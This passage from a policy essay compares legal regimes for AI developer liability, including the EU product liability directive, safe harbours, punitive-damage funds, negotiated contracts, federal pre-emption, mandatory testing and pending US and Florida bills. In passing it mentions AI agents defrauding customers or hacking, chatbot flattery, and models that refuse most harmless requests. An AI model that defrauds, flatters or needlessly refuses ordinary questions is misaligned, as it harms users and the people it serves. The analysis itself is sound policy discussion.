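The doctrine does not help plaintiffs to whom the developer owed no duty of care, including most people who suffer only financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover model behavior that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, such as an AI sales agent defrauding a customer. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, partly because users might then sue a developer for retiring a model they loved. Some users loved GPT-4o, and a developer that feared lawsuits from them might keep a flawed model in service.

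### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

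The directive treats software as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, but a court will presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. The presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that the developer cannot rebut it merely by proving reasonable care.

A developer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own computers therefore has to keep up with new research after the release.

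The defence does not excuse a company for being behind its field. The EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the 1985 version in 1997, held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. If a published method would have revealed a flaw, a developer cannot use the defence on the grounds that it never tried that method.

An English case from 2001 suggests another limit. Suppliers of donated blood knew that some bags carried hepatitis C but could not tell which ones. The judge rejected the defence because the suppliers knew the risk existed. On the same reasoning, a developer could not call its chatbot's flattery undiscoverable just because it could not predict which conversation would go wrong. It would have to pay for a known failure it could not prevent, which gives it a reason to fund research into how to prevent it. Courts in the EU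 need not follow this English ruling.

The incentive is much weaker for failures that nobody has yet imagined. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of containing such a flaw, which would cause $10 million of harm. Inventing a method to find it would cost $1 million, and repairing it another $2 million. Without the defence, doing nothing costs the developer $3 million on average, while inventing the method and making any necessary repair costs $1.6 million on average. The defence removes the $3 million cost of doing nothing, so the developer still has to use existing tests but has no financial reason to invent a better one.

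Supporters of the defence can reply that a company cannot price or insure against a risk that nobody has thought of, so it might keep a valuable product off the market. This argument is weaker for AI than for most products because a handful of companies have much of the expertise and evidence, so what is known about their models depends partly on what they choose to study.

Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body, so neither country's exclusion would cover a chatbot. The new directive lets states keep their existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December. They can also add exclusions for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could, for example, exclude the defence for companion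 chatbots, making developers liable for the chatbots' unknown flaws.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) uses the term "carrot" for an arrangement that gives developers immunity in exchange for measures such as independent audits and public disclosure. In principle, this immunity lets developers be open about their failures without risking liability.

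Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, suggests two ways to limit developers' liability. Developers could accept a central regulator, like the Food and Drug Administration, in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. Or industry or a standards body could set best practices, and companies that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. Ball has reservations about both approaches, because politics can distort a regulator's decisions and courts tend to erode legal limits over time.

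A safe harbour preserves useful answers only if its standard measures them. For example, a standard that required models to refuse 97% of harmful requests would protect the developer of the R2D version of Qwen3-8B, which also refuses most harmless requests, but not the developer of the far more useful PreSafe version. Adding a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests would encourage training that reduces both harmful answers and needless refusals. Even then, once a model met the standard, its developer would gain nothing in court from improving it further.

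A voluntary safe harbour might also fail to attract a developer that cannot pay for a disaster. In the earlier example of a $5 billion company, the basic safety programme and the remaining risk of bankruptcy together cost the company $60 million. It would therefore accept immunity in return for running the $50 million advanced programme, but not the $200 million comprehensive one, which would benefit society most.

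The Future of Life Institute's model bill gives developers some credit for safety work without promising them immunity. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider its testing, its safety protocols and the means for humans to control it. Developers would keep more of their incentive to exceed a fixed standard, but they would be less certain that their testing will help them in court.

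### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the damages a developer owes after losing a lawsuit over an injury if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. They could do the same if it had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk. The extra money could go to the plaintiff or the government.

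A small penalty for not testing might be enough to make testing the cheaper choice. In the earlier example, a developer paid $4 million if it did not test and $4.3 million if it tested and repaired its model, because the test records helped victims to sue. Adding 10% to the damages of a developer that had not tested would raise what it paid to $4.4 million. But if victims could prove only a tenth of the harm without the developer's records, its damages would be $1 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 million. Such penalties therefore work less well for slow, diffuse harms that are hard to prove without records, such as the effects of chatbots on critical thinking. Auditors can also choose easy tests, so a court would need to check what they tested.

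Ramakrishnan raises the possibility of making directors and senior officers personally liable for catastrophes if their company had not used independent auditors. They could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, but they would have their own money at stake when deciding whether to hire auditors, even if the company was close to bankruptcy.

He also suggests penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe it would probably have prevented by using a precaution that a comparable rival had adopted. This would spread good safety methods quickly, but it could also spread blocking. If one developer refused all questions about virology, its rivals would have reason to do the same, even if many biologists needed the answers. Limiting the penalty to precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including lost answers, would reduce this danger.

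Punitive awards could also go into a fund for safety research. Several states, including Georgia and Indiana, already take a share of some punitive awards, though not for AI research. Developers would be deterred equally because they would pay the same amount whoever received it, and the fund could pay for research that no developer would finance alone because rivals could copy the results.

Settlements could leave the fund with very little money. Suppose both sides expect a jury to award $1 million in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, three-quarters of which would go to the fund. After such a verdict, the plaintiff would receive $2 million and the developer would pay $5 million. If they settled for $3.5 million, both would be better off, but the fund would get nothing instead of $3 million. A regular charge on developers would be a steadier source of money. The fund also would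 not solve the problems with Weil's punitive damages for near misses.

### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Software companies have long disclaimed most liability in the terms their customers accept. Ball doubts AI developers can keep this protection and is not sure they should. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover beyond the florist's own insurance, but offer a hospital much less because its work is riskier. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to disclose basic information about how they trained and tested their models.

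A contract that sets a price for each use, instead of a flat monthly fee, would remove one cause of overrefusal. If an answer causes $1 of expected harm and a hospital will pay $1.20 for it, the developer can pay for the harm and still make money. A developer that reduces the harm to $0.20 can keep the savings or lower its price. For commercial customers that understand the risks, this pricing rewards both useful answers and research.

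Bystanders such as the murdered mother are the main difficulty, because they never agreed to a contract. Ball says contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a reader's comment on his essay points out that what a bystander would accept depends on what she could otherwise win in court. If she had no right to sue, neither the developer nor its customer would have much reason to protect her. Ball also acknowledges that his system would not suit a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic.

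### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules. The House of Representatives included the moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it. According to Weil, Frazier fears that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently while society is still forming its expectations of AI.

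Overrefusal gives Frazier's side another argument. Developers generally offer the same model nationwide, so a harsh rule in one state could lead a developer to block an answer everywhere. People in the other forty-nine states would lose the answer with no say in the rule.

Weil replies that the basic principles of negligence are similar across the country, and that strict liability creates no list of requirements that could differ between states. This reply addresses the complaint about compliance better than the one about overrefusal, because states may still disagree about which harms count, whether a chatbot is a product and how much a jury can award. Any of these differences could change what a developer blocks.

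More seriously, Weil doubts that Congress would replace the state rules. If it did not, pre-emption would leave nobody accountable. Developers could answer questions and keep candid records with less fear of lawsuits, but they would have little financial reason to protect bystanders. A federal liability rule would address Frazier's concern about inconsistency without this drawback, and Weil accepts there is an argument for one.

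### Required testing before release

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed safety rules might be premature. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that governments urgently need to require safety investigations, with independent checks, before anyone is hurt. He would keep tort law as a backstop because regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the companies they oversee.

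Required testing addresses two weaknesses of liability. A developer cannot avoid bad evidence by declining to look for it, and the requirement applies even to a developer that could never pay for a disaster it caused. If regulators can also delay a release, a failed test gives the developer an immediate reason to find out what is wrong with its model.

Weil prefers liability because regulation requires people to agree in advance on which risks matter and how much to spend on reducing them. Under liability, a developer pays only for harm that occurs and can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. He also argues that companies have little reason to do more than regulators require, and that an approval system offers limited incentives once a product is approved. These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but weaker reasons to rely on liability for catastrophes that a developer could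 not pay for.

### The proposals compared

The table gives the likely direction of each rule's effects. It assumes that pre-emption removes state liability without replacing it.

| Rule | Useful answers | Research spending | Testing and disclosure | Very large harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction doctrine | Mostly preserved | Rises for clear malfunctions, less if juries excuse careful developers | Better if developers must prove their care | Little effect |
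| EU directive with its defence | Some pressure to refuse | Rises for known failures, not unknown ones | Developers must use existing tests | Little effect |
| Safe harbour | Preserved if the standard limits overrefusal | Rises only until the developer meets the standard | Better if audits are a condition | Helps only if the conditions are cheap enough |
| Extra damages for not investigating | Little direct effect | Rises when testing reveals a flaw | Better where victims can sue | Weak, unless directors are personally liable |
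| Punitive awards paid into a fund | More pressure to refuse | Rises if settlements do not bypass the fund | Records become riskier | Limited by the developer's assets |
| Negotiated contracts | Preserved where customers pay for the risk | Rises for failures that hurt customers | Depends on disclosure terms | Not covered |
| Pre-emption alone | Preserved | Depends on customers | Less fear of records, but less need for a defence | No deterrent |
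| Required testing | Depends on whether tests count overrefusal | Rises until the model passes | Much better | Strongest, because it does not depend on assets |

Required testing and liability for malfunctions would work well together. Testing covers disasters too large for damages to deter, and liability gives a developer some reason to keep improving a model after it passes the tests. Research grants would still be needed for discoveries that rivals could easily copy.

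### Bills in Congress and Florida

Most federal proposals on AI liability are drafts or have made little progress. On 3 August 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of bills by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. As of June 2026, the legislation database BillTrack50 showed no progress beyond the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025.

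The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would let individuals and governments sue developers for defective design or a failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill. Contracts could not waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would rule out much of Ball's system. States could keep stronger protections.

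If a developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business using its model could be liable in its place. This would give businesses a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for the harm they caused. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over past injuries. That would help some victims, but it could not make developers take more care with models they had already released.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had also introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable, under both civil and criminal law, for hacking by their AI agents. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

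Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

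Trahan had also worked with the Republican representative Jay Obernolte on the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, developers of the most advanced models would face mandatory outside audits, reporting duties and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. This resembles the bargain behind a safe harbour, although its effect on lawsuits would depend on whether the pre-emption covered ordinary tort claims as well as state AI statutes.

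Senators were negotiating a similar exchange in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would then need evidence of their safety work before an accident, so they would gain less by not testing.

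Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act also combines a duty of care with pre-emption of some state laws. But states could still give people greater protection, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) doubts that the act would create the single national rulebook it promises.

In September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for legislation imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). They could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed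 monitor or suspension of their activity in the state.

A developer can have practical control in this sense without being able to guarantee what its model will write. The threat of suspension could influence even a company that couldn't pay damages. But many of the crimes would involve misuse, where a criminal and an innocent user may need the same answer. Unless the law excused developers that had taken reasonable precautions, they could most easily avoid its penalties by refusing both users.
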